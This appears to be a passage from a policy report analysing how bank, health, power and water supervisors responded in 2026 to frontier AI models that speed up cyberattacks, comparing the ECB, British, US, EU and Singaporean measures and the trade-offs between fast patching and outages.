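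| 7 July | 91 | The ECB sends its letter, and the ESRB publishes its warning |
| August | 116 to 146 | Three EU financial authorities publish a joint statement |
| 31 October | 207 | Banks' plans are due at the ECB |
| Week of 30 November | 237 to 243 | Singapore puts its financial sector on "high alert" |

The April messages were quick but general. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks, wanted them to "redouble efforts" on security and to patch promptly. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission expected the firms it licenses to be "on the front foot every day", according to Retail Banker International. Banks had heard this kind of advice for years, and a security manager would have struggled to tell from it what to do differently.

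The ECB's letter was far more specific, but it went out 28 days after Claude Fable 5's public release, and banks had until 144 days after the release to submit their plans. Some of the delay was due to coordination. The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June, with the October deadline for banks' plans already included, but held it until the ECB's letter was ready twelve days later.

A supervisor can quickly send firms a short, useful instruction and follow it with more detail. In April, the ECB could have sent banks one paragraph containing a single instruction, such as to report how long they take to patch internet-facing systems, and the date of a fuller letter.

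### The ECB's letter

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. She told them in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) that AI brings few entirely new risks but makes existing ones arrive faster and on a larger scale. She described the change as long-term rather than "a risk tied to any single tool".

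The letter relies on DORA, which already obliges banks to manage technology risk, and creates no new rules. This let the ECB act in three months, whereas a new law would have taken years. The drawback is that a bank that thought it complied with DORA before the July letter could have decided afterwards that it still did. To prevent that, the letter requires each bank to write something down.

Each bank had to send an action plan with measures, resources, named responsibilities and dates to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national staff who oversee that bank. Names and dates let supervisors check the plan. For example, if a bank promises that its head of infrastructure will cut the time for patching remote-access products from 20 days to five by March, an examiner can find out in an afternoon whether that happened. A promise to "improve patching" is too vague to check, even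 a year later.

Buch also set priorities for banks. In the short term, they should patch faster, improve their monitoring and check on their suppliers, starting with anything an outsider can reach from the internet. Cloud and in-house systems can follow, beginning with critical internal systems and security tools. Replacing outdated technology and improving recovery are longer-term measures. Buch also asked banks to assume when planning that attackers will get past the outer defences.

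The ECB will compare the plans across banks and share its conclusions. This could reveal problems that no single plan would show. For example, if 40 banks plan to replace the same firewall in the first quarter of 2027, its maker won't have enough engineers, and most of the banks will finish late.

To free staff for this work, the ECB moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider postponing inspections and previously ordered repairs that fell outside the priority areas but needed the same technical staff. Banks were to deal with old findings inside the priority areas, including those from the 2024 stress test, "without delay". Freeing staff is probably the most useful idea in the letter, because the people who fill in a bank's IT questionnaire often know which servers are out of date.

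The letter also gives banks no target for patching time and no guidance on how much disruption they may cause in order to patch. Banks remain "fully accountable" for services they outsource, even though a bank can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't written.

In the letter, Buch treated the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers as a slower job and promised a separate letter about it. That soon became outdated. By early December, banks were hurrying to upgrade after warnings that frontier AI models might themselves threaten the encryption that protects customer data. Boston Consulting Group estimated that a fast upgrade would cost the industry $25 billion, according to *网安威胁正烧向银行？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 财联社.

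### Britain and the other European authorities

The FCA and the other British authorities published their statement 53 days before the ECB's letter and asked for less. The statement covers governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery. According to a footnote, it isn't meant to introduce new expectations. The authorities expect firms that have "underinvested in core cyber security fundamentals" to become steadily more exposed. They also want firms to consider whether they have suitable insurance.

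In August the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published a joint statement. PwC's *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision* (2026) describes its aim as a consistent approach across the financial sector. The statement creates no new obligations either, according to Linklaters (2026), but suggests actions such as listing all IT assets by importance and exposure, and testing continuity plans against the failure of several systems at once.

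| | British statement | ECB letter | Statement of the three EU authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All regulated financial firms | Large euro-area banks | Financial firms across the EU |
| Patching | Faster and at scale, "while mitigating the operational risks" | Faster, "while maintaining operational stability" | Proactive, to shorten the exposure window |
| What firms send in | Nothing | An action plan | Nothing |
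| Deadline | None | 31 October | None, but governance changes "without delay" |
| Next step | Monitoring, and work with an industry group | Talks with each bank and a comparison of plans | Talks with critical suppliers |

The work with suppliers may matter most, because a letter to a bank cannot fix weaknesses at its suppliers. The three authorities have begun asking the key technology suppliers they oversee under DORA how they find and reduce such risks. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European authorities have come under pressure to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

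The ECB letter required more of bank boards than the British statement did. A euro-area bank's board had to approve a budget, responsible staff and deadlines, or explain to its supervisors why it hadn't. A British bank's board can read the statement and accept its security chief's assurance that everything is in hand. However, the British statement also reached insurers, brokers and payment firms that the ECB doesn't supervise, and did so in May.

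### The American approach

After the April meeting, American regulators said much less in public. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that they still had no formal expectations for banks on the subject as of 29 May. The ECB's letter covered the European units of four big American banks, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so those units had to send the ECB a written plan (Pape, 2026).

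American supervisors did question banks in private. In June, examiners were raising banks' use of AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that by October three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, wanted to know whether banks used Chinese AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control systems that increasingly act by themselves. Private questions can get candid answers, but banks that weren't questioned learn nothing from them.

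Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for a lighter and more varied approach. In a speech to a government round table on 1 May, she treated AI as critical to cybersecurity (Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). She also called for guidance that can adapt as the technology changes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). In July she said that what suits large banks with complex uses of AI is "not appropriate for smaller institutions" (ICBA (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk*). In September she wanted boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents, but again wanted oversight to depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*).

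If a bank with two IT employees has to write a plan like the one the ECB wants, they will spend weeks on it, and they are also the people who install the patches. But size is a poor guide to exposure. The credit unions hit in 2023 were small, yet they depended on the same faulty product as large banks. A small bank with that product needs the patch as soon as a large one does, though it can do without the long plan. Supervisors could therefore require less paperwork from small banks while setting patching deadlines according to exposure.

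Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told the US Treasury secretary in a letter on 3 June that cuts to the examiner workforce were leaving the financial system more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Federal Reserve had announced a 30 per cent cut in its supervision staff the previous October, according to another letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

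Bank examiners' main tool short of punishment is the "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must deal with a risk. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit these notices. Senators opposed the change in a February 2026 release from the Senate Banking Committee. The proposal would also narrow what the agencies can call an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Democratic lawmakers say this would make examiners wait until harm is evident and ignore unlikely catastrophes, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*. Citing AI risks, Senator Warren has since asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

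Bowman's side replies that examiners who send a bank fifty minor criticisms take time away from the serious ones, and the Federal Reserve has told its staff to put material risks first. Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach* (2026) notes that cybersecurity still counts as a material risk, and *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2026) quotes Bowman as saying the Fed will "continue to issue findings" on risk management. The ECB similarly let less urgent repairs wait, but it did so to press harder on cybersecurity, while the American changes raise the threshold for criticism in general.

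The disagreement is about whether an examiner can formally criticise a bank for an unpatched product that nobody has attacked yet. Such a flaw has done no financial damage and probably won't do any on a given day. If the new standard doesn't count it as "material", Warren is right that examiners will be too late, because a model can build the exploit within hours of the patch. She has much less to worry about if the standard does count it. The agencies could resolve most of the disagreement by publishing a few examples of cyber weaknesses that still justify a formal notice.

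The OCC has given its examiners a framework for judging how national banks use AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order of October 2026. The framework covers uses such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Under the framework, controls should depend on the damage a system could do, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a highly capable one that only drafts memos. Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate limit for it.

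The OCC's framework partly fills a gap by including agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. As of September, federal banking agencies had left such systems out of their guidance all year, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, have also published questions and risk levels for examining banks' AI (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

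Both documents focus on the AI that a bank itself uses. The OCC framework isn't designed for a bank that uses no AI but lets its staff log in through an old remote-access product, although an attacker with a frontier model could do that bank great harm. The framework would have been useful in a case like the Binance theft, in which hackers hijacked the victim's own AI tool, but it would have done little for the credit unions in 2023.

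### Faster patching and the risk of outages

Nearly all of these messages ask firms to patch faster. Banks patch slowly because changes to live systems can cause outages. To reduce that risk, they adopted change controls, under which a bank normally tests a change on a copy of the system, gets approval, picks a quiet night and prepares a way to undo it.

Britain's NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", and Buch's annex refers banks to its advice. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) says that when too many critical patches arrive together, banks may have to choose between staying exposed to attack and testing less, which risks bringing down their own systems.

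Even a bank that tests every patch as carefully as before will have more outages in a wave. Suppose that each tested patch has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an outage. With n patches, the chance of at least one outage is

1 − 0.995^n

which is about 10 per cent for 20 patches and 63 per cent for 200. To keep the risk at 10 per cent with 200 patches, the bank would have to make each one ten times safer while also working faster. When supervisors ask for both speed and stability, they are asking for something that most banks can't do with their present staff and tools.

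They could instead ask for speed where it matters most. If a bank tests a patch for t days while attackers already have an exploit, its expected loss is roughly

t × a × A + p × B

where a is the chance of a successful attack each day, A is the cost of that attack, p is the chance that the patch causes an outage and B is the cost of the outage. Suppose that p is 5 per cent with no testing, 1 per cent after five days and 0.5 per cent after 20 days, and that a successful attack costs $20 million. An outage costs $2 million at a remote-access gateway and $20 million at the core ledger, where the bank records what every customer owns. All these figures are invented.

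| System | Chance of attack each day | No testing | 5 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 0.5% | $100,000 | $520,000 | $2,010,000 |
| Core ledger | 0.001% | $1,000,000 | $201,000 | $104,000 |
| Core ledger, attackers 100 times as likely to succeed | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The bank should patch the gateway at once and accept a small risk of an outage. It should test the ledger patch for 20 days, or for about five if better models make attacks on the ledger a hundred times as likely. Even in that case, skipping the tests would be the worst choice. A single patching deadline for all systems would be wrong for at least one of them. Buch's order of work puts internet-facing systems first, which fits this result. It would fit better if the ECB also said that core systems may take longer.

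Standard Chartered faced the conflict on 5 December, when it told MAS that it would suspend online and mobile banking while it added security controls. The bank posted maintenance notices in markets including Hong Kong, India, Kenya and Botswana, without giving a reason or an expected end. In Singapore the interruption lasted more than 24 hours, according to data from the monitoring site Downdetector cited by 财联社. Singapore has required banks to keep total unplanned outages of critical systems below four hours a year, and has scrutinised lenders whose services were down for too long.

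It is for MAS to decide whether a deliberate suspension counts as unplanned, but the bank faced an outage limit from the same supervisor that had just put the sector on high alert. Some banks will put off urgent fixes if they expect punishment for every hour offline, defeating the purpose of the alert. But if a bank can excuse any outage by mentioning security, customers will suffer from poor planning. A supervisor could state in advance that a bank may take a service down for an urgent fix if it tells the supervisor first, keeps cards and cash machines working, and gives customers a reason and an expected end time.

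HSBC stopped all non-mandatory system changes until the end of 2026 and put its available technology staff on cyber defence, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). This frees testers and leaves fewer changes that could clash with a patch. The freeze can't last, because some of the postponed projects will replace the old systems that attackers prefer.

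A bank can also hire more security staff, but the sector as a whole can't do so quickly. In *HSBC's entire team is focused on cybersecurity*, Butcher (2026) reports that a Malaysian bank had just recruited one of HSBC's senior security specialists. When every supervisor asks every bank to strengthen its security team in the same quarter, some banks do so by hiring staff from other banks.

### Public alarm and product names

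A public warning about bank security could frighten customers into moving their money, which would harm banks that nobody has attacked. The ESRB lists a loss of confidence among the dangers. This is a reason to keep the weaknesses of particular banks private, but a weaker reason to avoid general warnings, because a customer who reads that all banks face a threat has no obvious safer bank to move to.

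The events of 2026 don't suggest that general warnings cause panic. Four months after the ECB's letter and the ESRB's warning appeared on the same day, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) described euro-area banks' capital and liquidity as robust. But no AI-driven attack had caused a major bank failure by then, and the same warning might have a very different effect in the week after such a failure.

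Saying nothing also has risks. Standard Chartered's customers couldn't reach their accounts and had to guess why, and many would naturally have suspected hackers. In Botswana, the bank blamed a system fault. MAS explained publicly that the suspension resulted from the bank's own decision to add security controls, which was probably more reassuring than the bank's notices. Supervisors should have a similar statement ready before a large patching effort.

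Supervisors also have to decide whether to name specific products in their warnings. Singapore's April advisory described the danger without mentioning Claude Mythos. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has named Mythos, GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH in its warnings, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Naming a product helps security teams find its test results and judge them for themselves. But a warning that named only Mythos could have led banks to think they were safe until Anthropic released it, even though GPT-5.5 soon matched it.

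Naming a model in an official warning also gives its developer free publicity, which helps a company that sells defensive tools. In November Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, compared relying on frontier models for protection to buying fire extinguishers from an arsonist. Supervisors should probably describe the ability in the warning itself and list the models that have it in an annex, which they can update without writing to every chief executive again.

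### A message that a bank could act on

After AISI published its results on the hardened test network in December, a supervisor could have sent its banks a letter like this one. The deadlines and limits are invented.

> AI models can now take over a well-maintained company network that nobody is defending, typically for less than $500. Attackers may get a similar model without safeguards between March and June. By 18 December, please list every product through which someone can reach your network from the internet, and name the manager responsible for each. From then on, install critical patches for these products within 72 hours, or disconnect the products. Keep testing patches for your core ledger as usual. You may take online banking down for up to eight hours for this work if you call our duty officer first and keep cards and cash machines running. Your annual IT questionnaire can wait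 until April. We will write again on 29 January, or sooner if attackers start using such a model.

The letter begins with the evidence, so that a security chief can use it to ask the board for money. The supervisor then asks for a few things that an examiner can check, and lets the bank disconnect a product when the vendor has no patch. The supervisor also makes an allowance for outages and postpones a questionnaire, because otherwise the letter would only add to the bank's work. The letter gives the date of the next one so that it doesn't stay in force after its facts are out of date.

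The 72-hour deadline is the weakest part, because a supervisor that doesn't know how long its banks take now can't tell whether the deadline is demanding or impossible. A small bank may also depend entirely on a supplier. In that case, the supervisor should send a copy to the supplier and ask the bank only to confirm that the work is done.

### Whether such messages change what banks do

The banks' action plans could have provided the first good evidence, but the ECB hasn't yet published any findings from them. It was assessing the plans on 9 November. On 7 December Buch said the assessment was still going on and that the ECB would share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Even good plans wouldn't show whether the banks can carry them out.

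Other evidence from the euro area is discouraging. In November, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters. Buch also had to remind banks in her letter to deal with open findings from a stress test two years earlier. Some had still not finished the repairs, even though they had received individual findings, which carry more force than a letter. Perhaps the repairs were unavoidably slow, since replacing an old core system takes years.

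HSBC and Standard Chartered sharply changed their behaviour. Both acted in about the same week as AISI's results and Singapore's high alert, and at least five months after the British statement and the ECB's letter. HSBC said no particular event had prompted its decision. The supervisors' messages may have influenced the banks, but so may the test results, the fears about encryption or the attacks on banks in Japan and South Korea.

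A supervisor could measure the effect of its next letter by comparing banks that receive it with similar banks that don't. The ECB is well placed to do this, because it writes to large banks and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. Suppose that the large banks' average time to patch internet-facing systems falls from 30 days to 18 after a letter, while banks just below the size limit go from 32 days to 26. The large banks improved by 12 days, but the others improved by six without a letter, so the letter may account for the remaining

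(30 − 18) − (32 − 26) = 6 days.

The estimate would be too low if the smaller banks had also read the published letter and acted on it, and too high if the large banks had sped up for another reason, such as early access to a better model. Banks might also improve their average by rushing trivial patches, so the supervisor should count only flaws that attackers are known to use.

The comparison needs figures from before the letter. The ECB moved its questionnaire from September to February, which saved banks some work but left it without answers from the middle of the period it would most like to study. A supervisor that wants to grant the same relief could still ask about patching times on schedule and postpone the other questions.

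## Hospitals, power and water

Bank supervisors spent much of 2026 asking for faster patches. That advice suits the office computers and remote-access products that hospitals, power companies and water utilities have in common with banks, but not an infusion pump feeding a drug into a patient or a controller that runs a pumping station. The owner of such a device usually can't change its software or switch it off at will, and may keep it for decades.

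Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). This figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a company announcement about research into faster patching. If exploits arrive on day 1 instead of day 14, the exposure window for a bank that patches on day 30 nearly doubles, from 16 days to 29. For a hospital that patches on day 491, it grows by less than 3 per cent, from 477 days to 490.

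The low cost of new models therefore increases the hospital's risk, while their speed hardly changes it. Old and obscure equipment had some protection because few attackers bothered to learn how it works. A model that can read unfamiliar code for a few hundred dollars removes much of that protection. Faster patching won't restore it, since a hospital that halved its patching time would still be exposed for about eight months.

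### One infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many pumps connect to the hospital's network to receive dose limits and send back records. On 21 December 2021 CISA published several flaws in one such system, Fresenius Kabi's Agilia Connect. An attacker could have used them to change settings remotely, according to *Cybersecurity*, a web page of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

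Only Fresenius Kabi could write the fix. Compliancy Group's *Cybersecurity Practice #9*, a guide for larger health organisations, recommends installing patches that the device's maker has released. This applies even when the flaw is in another company's component, such as Windows, because a general patch might stop the pump from working properly. The maker also has to validate the change by testing whether the pump still delivers the right dose. The FDA usually doesn't review a patch that only improves security, so a hospital that blames the regulator for a late patch is often mistaken.

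The hospital then has to find its pumps. Suppose it has 600, and two technicians can each update and check 12 a day. They would need 25 working days, and they can update a pump only between patients. Hodson notes that clinical staff add to the delay because they fear an update will disrupt their work.

About 1,200 of the Fresenius Kabi pumps needed new hardware, so a software update could not fix them. The company told hospitals to rely on CISA's temporary measures until it could replace the parts. Other devices are never repaired, and Battelle's *The Long Shadow of Old Tech* notes that the source code or original documentation is sometimes gone. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), commissioned by the FDA, adds that some devices on sale today already count as "legacy" and that removing old ones can endanger patients.

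A patch can also harm patients. In August 2017 the FDA announced a security update for Abbott's pacemakers, which about 465,000 Americans carried. Based on past updates, the estimated chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely was 0.003 per cent. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if every patient had taken the update, and there were no known attacks at the time. The FDA told patients to discuss the update with their doctors at the next regular visit, which was sensible in 2017. If a new AI model made such attacks easier, that advice might no longer be right, and someone would have to weigh the risks again.

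### One industrial controller

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and opens valves or starts pumps. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees American drinking water, issued a joint warning about these controllers. Hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting them at water and wastewater plants and had disrupted some of the plants, according to EPA (2026). The Virginia Department of Health's *Iranian Affiliated Cyber Actors Threat* (2026) lists internet-connected controllers made by Rockwell Automation among the targets.

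Rockwell writes the software inside its controllers, but it can't validate a new version for every plant, because each plant runs its own program on top. The utility or its contractor has to load the update onto a spare controller and check that the pumps still start and stop when they should. Installing the update means stopping whatever the controller runs. A water company may manage that in an hour if its tanks are full, but a power station may wait for its next planned shutdown, which can be a year away.

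Some flaws in controllers can't be patched. In February 2021, researchers from the security firm Claroty and two other groups disclosed such a flaw in Rockwell's Logix controllers. Rockwell's engineering software used a secret key to prove its identity to a controller, so anyone who extracted the key could pose as that software and rewrite the controller's program. Rockwell concluded that no patch could fix this and advised owners to keep the controllers away from other networks and to turn the switch on each one to "run", which blocks changes to the program over the network. Turning the switch takes a minute, but someone has to drive to the pumping station to do it, and again whenever an engineer needs to change the program.

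### When there is no patch

A compensating control is a measure that reduces the danger from a flaw without removing it. The switch on the Logix controller is one. Others include letting a device run only approved programs, replacing default passwords and putting devices on a separate network.

Separation limits a device to the few connections it needs. A pump needs to reach its own server, but not the billing office or the internet. An attacker who tricks a billing clerk then can't get directly to the pump, even if it is unpatched. But most separated networks have openings. The maker may need remote access for repairs, technicians carry laptops between networks, and the pump's server is usually connected to the patient records. Mythos Preview has already taken over a simulated industrial plant, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a long chain of steps will deter attackers. Separation probably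 helps most against attackers who scan the whole internet for easy victims, like those in the April warning.

It also requires a list of devices. Nastassia Tamari, who heads the FDA's device cybersecurity division, told MedTech Dive that nobody knows how many legacy devices hospitals have and that the problem has "no answer right now".

If separation fails, people may have to do the work by hand. Earlier Iranian attacks forced some American water systems back to manual operation for a time, according to an EPA advisory quoted in AWWA's *Cyber threats expected on water systems* (2026). A utility can only do this if it has enough staff. For example, a utility with 40 pumping stations might need to visit each one every eight hours. If each visit takes an hour and a half including travel, that is 180 hours of work a day. Six operators working eight hours each provide 48 hours, enough for ten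 stations. The utility needs to know in advance which ten keep the hospital and the fire hydrants supplied.

Hospitals can disconnect infusion pumps from the network and have nurses type in the doses, though the dose limits stored in the pumps slowly go out of date. They can also keep records on paper and divert ambulances, but diversion works only while a neighbouring hospital is open. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre for sharing threat information, says in *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* that its main fear is fast, coordinated outages across a large area. Manual workarounds are designed for a short disruption at one hospital, but a shared flaw could disrupt every hospital in a region at once.

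### Health supervisors

The FDA has real power over the makers of new medical devices. Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers to submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software before they can sell a new internet-capable device. They must also provide patches on a regular cycle, and faster for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. Health-ISAC (2025) reports that the FDA still receives outdated software lists and weak penetration tests.

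The FDA explains what it expects in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance it last revised in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. The revision made only minor changes, mostly to match new rules on quality management (DLA Piper (2026)). The guidance doesn't mandate specific technical measures (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*). Section 524B doesn't cover a pump that a hospital bought in 2015, unless the maker changes it enough to need a new review.

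Since 2016, the FDA has offered makers of devices already in use a way to avoid a formal report when they learn of a dangerous flaw. The maker should tell customers within 30 days, deliver a fix within 60 and share the information with an industry group. If it does so and knows of no serious harm, the FDA doesn't insist on the report. These deadlines now conflict with those set by researchers who find flaws. From January 2028, Google's Project Zero will publish flaws after 30 days, so a maker that meets the FDA's deadlines could deliver its fix a month after attackers have read the details.

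When the FDA tells the public about a flaw, it weighs the chance of an attack against the harm of going without the device. Its advice has varied widely:

- Hospira Symbiq infusion pumps, 2015: stop using them.
- Medtronic heart implants, March 2019: keep using them as intended.
- Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps, June 2019: replace them with safer models.
- Contec patient monitors, January 2025: disconnect them from the network, and stop using any that depend on remote monitoring.

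The FDA says it knows of no injury or death from an attack on any device in its alerts. That record supports the agency's caution about removing devices, but it comes from a period when few people had the skill to attack a pacemaker.

AI models have started to find such flaws. In October 2026 Google announced that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical one that exposes sensitive data in hospital software used worldwide, but didn't name the vendor (Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Withholding the name protects hospitals until there is a patch, but it also prevents them from finding out whether they should restrict access to the software in the meantime.

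The FDA cannot make a hospital install a patch. The US health department, HHS, can investigate and fine hospitals for failing to protect patient data, and in January 2025 it proposed requiring them to separate their networks and install critical patches within 15 days. HHS's broader security goals are voluntary. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, recommends those goals and two new industry guides on AI. Both guides cover AI that hospitals buy and use, so, like the OCC's framework for banks, they offer little to a hospital whose main problem is attackers using a better model.

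England's National Health Service (NHS) differs because the state pays for most hospitals as well as regulating them. NHS England can issue a high-severity alert, which hospitals must acknowledge within 48 hours and act on within 14 days. NHS England has less power over suppliers. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the two most affected hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 appointments. In May 2025, NHS leaders asked suppliers to sign a voluntary security charter.

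### Power and water supervisors

The power sector has the strongest rules of the three. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A company that breaks them can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation.

NERC's patching standard already allows for equipment that can't be changed quickly. For its more important systems, a utility must check for new patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, it must install each patch that applies or write a dated plan for reducing the danger without it. A utility can therefore take up to 70 days to do either, even if an exploit appears on day 1. NERC could shorten the deadline for the plan without changing the one for the patch, since a plan can call for disconnecting a device, which rarely needs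 a planned shutdown.

NERC also runs a centre that shares threat information around the clock. Ball (2025) told Congress that sharing is voluntary and that the centre is separate from NERC's enforcement staff so that utilities will trust it.

The standards mostly leave out the local lines that bring power to homes, and they are less demanding for sites that NERC's criteria rate as low-impact. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary from October, FERC's auditors found affiliates and vendors controlling many generators together, and shared control centres with a low-impact rating. One break-in at such a centre could affect far more power than the rating implies.

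Water has the weakest rules. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, a utility that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its computers, and certify to the EPA every five years that it has done so. Most utilities are smaller than this and have no such duty. In May 2024 the EPA said over 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September broke basic requirements of this law. The EPA also publishes advice, including ten recommendations in 2025. Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks* describes these as non-regulatory but backed by more inspections.

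In 2026, the EPA could have used the five-year cycle to ask utilities serving between 3,301 and 49,999 people to consider an attacker with a frontier model. These utilities had to certify new assessments by 30 June, twelve weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, and their emergency plans are due six months later. Their next round comes in 2031.

The European Union covers all three sectors in one law, the NIS2 directive, which member states had to adopt by October 2024. National authorities can inspect larger hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers, give them binding instructions, and fine the most important ones up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Firms must send an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The directive mostly exempts small firms, and many countries adopted it late, so inspection of similar water companies could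 range from strict to almost none, depending on the country.

Singapore also uses one law, under which its Cyber Security Agency oversees critical systems in 11 sectors, including energy, water and healthcare. Owners must report serious incidents within two hours, assess their risks every year and pay for an audit every two years. The agency can therefore send a single instruction to a hospital, a power station and a waterworks, which would take at least four bodies in the United States.

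### What they did after April 2026

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | EPA and three other agencies | Warning about Iranian-affiliated attacks on industrial equipment |
| 15 April | Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Advisory on frontier AI |
| May | NERC | Highest-level alert, about large computing sites that suddenly stop drawing power |
| 12 May | Health-ISAC, an industry body | Bulletin on Mythos Preview |
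| August | CHAI, a health industry coalition | Work group on the cyber risks of frontier models |
| 11 September | EU | Makers of products such as controllers must report exploited flaws within 24 hours |
| October | FERC staff | Audit findings, including on access to AI tools |
| 26 October | White House and HHS | Free security help for rural hospitals in South Carolina |
| By 9 November | FDA | Recall of medical imaging software with a security flaw |

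Health-ISAC and CHAI, the two bodies that spoke most directly to American hospitals about frontier models, had no power over the hospitals. Thirty-five days after Claude Mythos was announced, Health-ISAC published *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), which predicted that Chinese companies would match the model within 6 to 12 months. CHAI planned to write playbooks for defending against such models and for using them, according to *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026).

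As of early December, the FDA appears to have published nothing on what models like Mythos Preview mean for medical devices. The EPA seems not to have followed its April warning with one about attackers who use AI, although it had discussed AI with utilities in February (Water Online, *EPA Threat Briefing Highlights Expanding Cyber, Physical, And AI Risks*). Both agencies kept working on ordinary flaws. The EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 (EPA (2026)). The recall in November concerned IntelePACS, a program for storing and viewing scans. Its flaw let attackers take over an administrator's session and alter or delete images. The maker told hospitals to restrict access while it wrote patches (Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*). Restricting access first was right for a product without a patch, whether or not attackers were using AI.

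NERC's May alert shows what a prepared supervisor can do. In it, NERC set out seven actions and gave companies until 3 August to respond. NERC could also have used the alert to collect a list of controllers that no one can patch.

### The Change Healthcare attack

Hospitals can lose services for reasons other than slow repair. On 21 February 2024 ransomware struck Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. The attackers had got in nine days earlier by using a stolen password on a remote-access page that didn't require a second proof of identity, so they didn't need a new flaw or an AI model.

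UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare's systems to stop the attack from spreading, which also stopped the payments that ran through them. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94 per cent reported financial damage, a third said that the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue, and 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The association represents hospitals and was asking for help at the time, so the answers may overstate the harm. In a separate American Medical Association survey, 55 per cent of the medical practices that replied said that owners had used their own money to cover costs. UnitedHealth later estimated that the attack had cost it about $3.1 billion that year and that the attackers had taken the data of about 190 million people.

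The attack on Change Healthcare interrupted payments to hospitals without touching their own computers, so even perfect patching by the hospitals wouldn't have prevented it. HHS opened an investigation into Change Healthcare in March, but hospitals needed cash first. The government offered early Medicare payments on 9 March, 17 days after the attack, and eventually advanced more than $3 billion. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion. A supervisor that had decided beforehand who qualifies for emergency payments might have avoided most of the 17-day delay.

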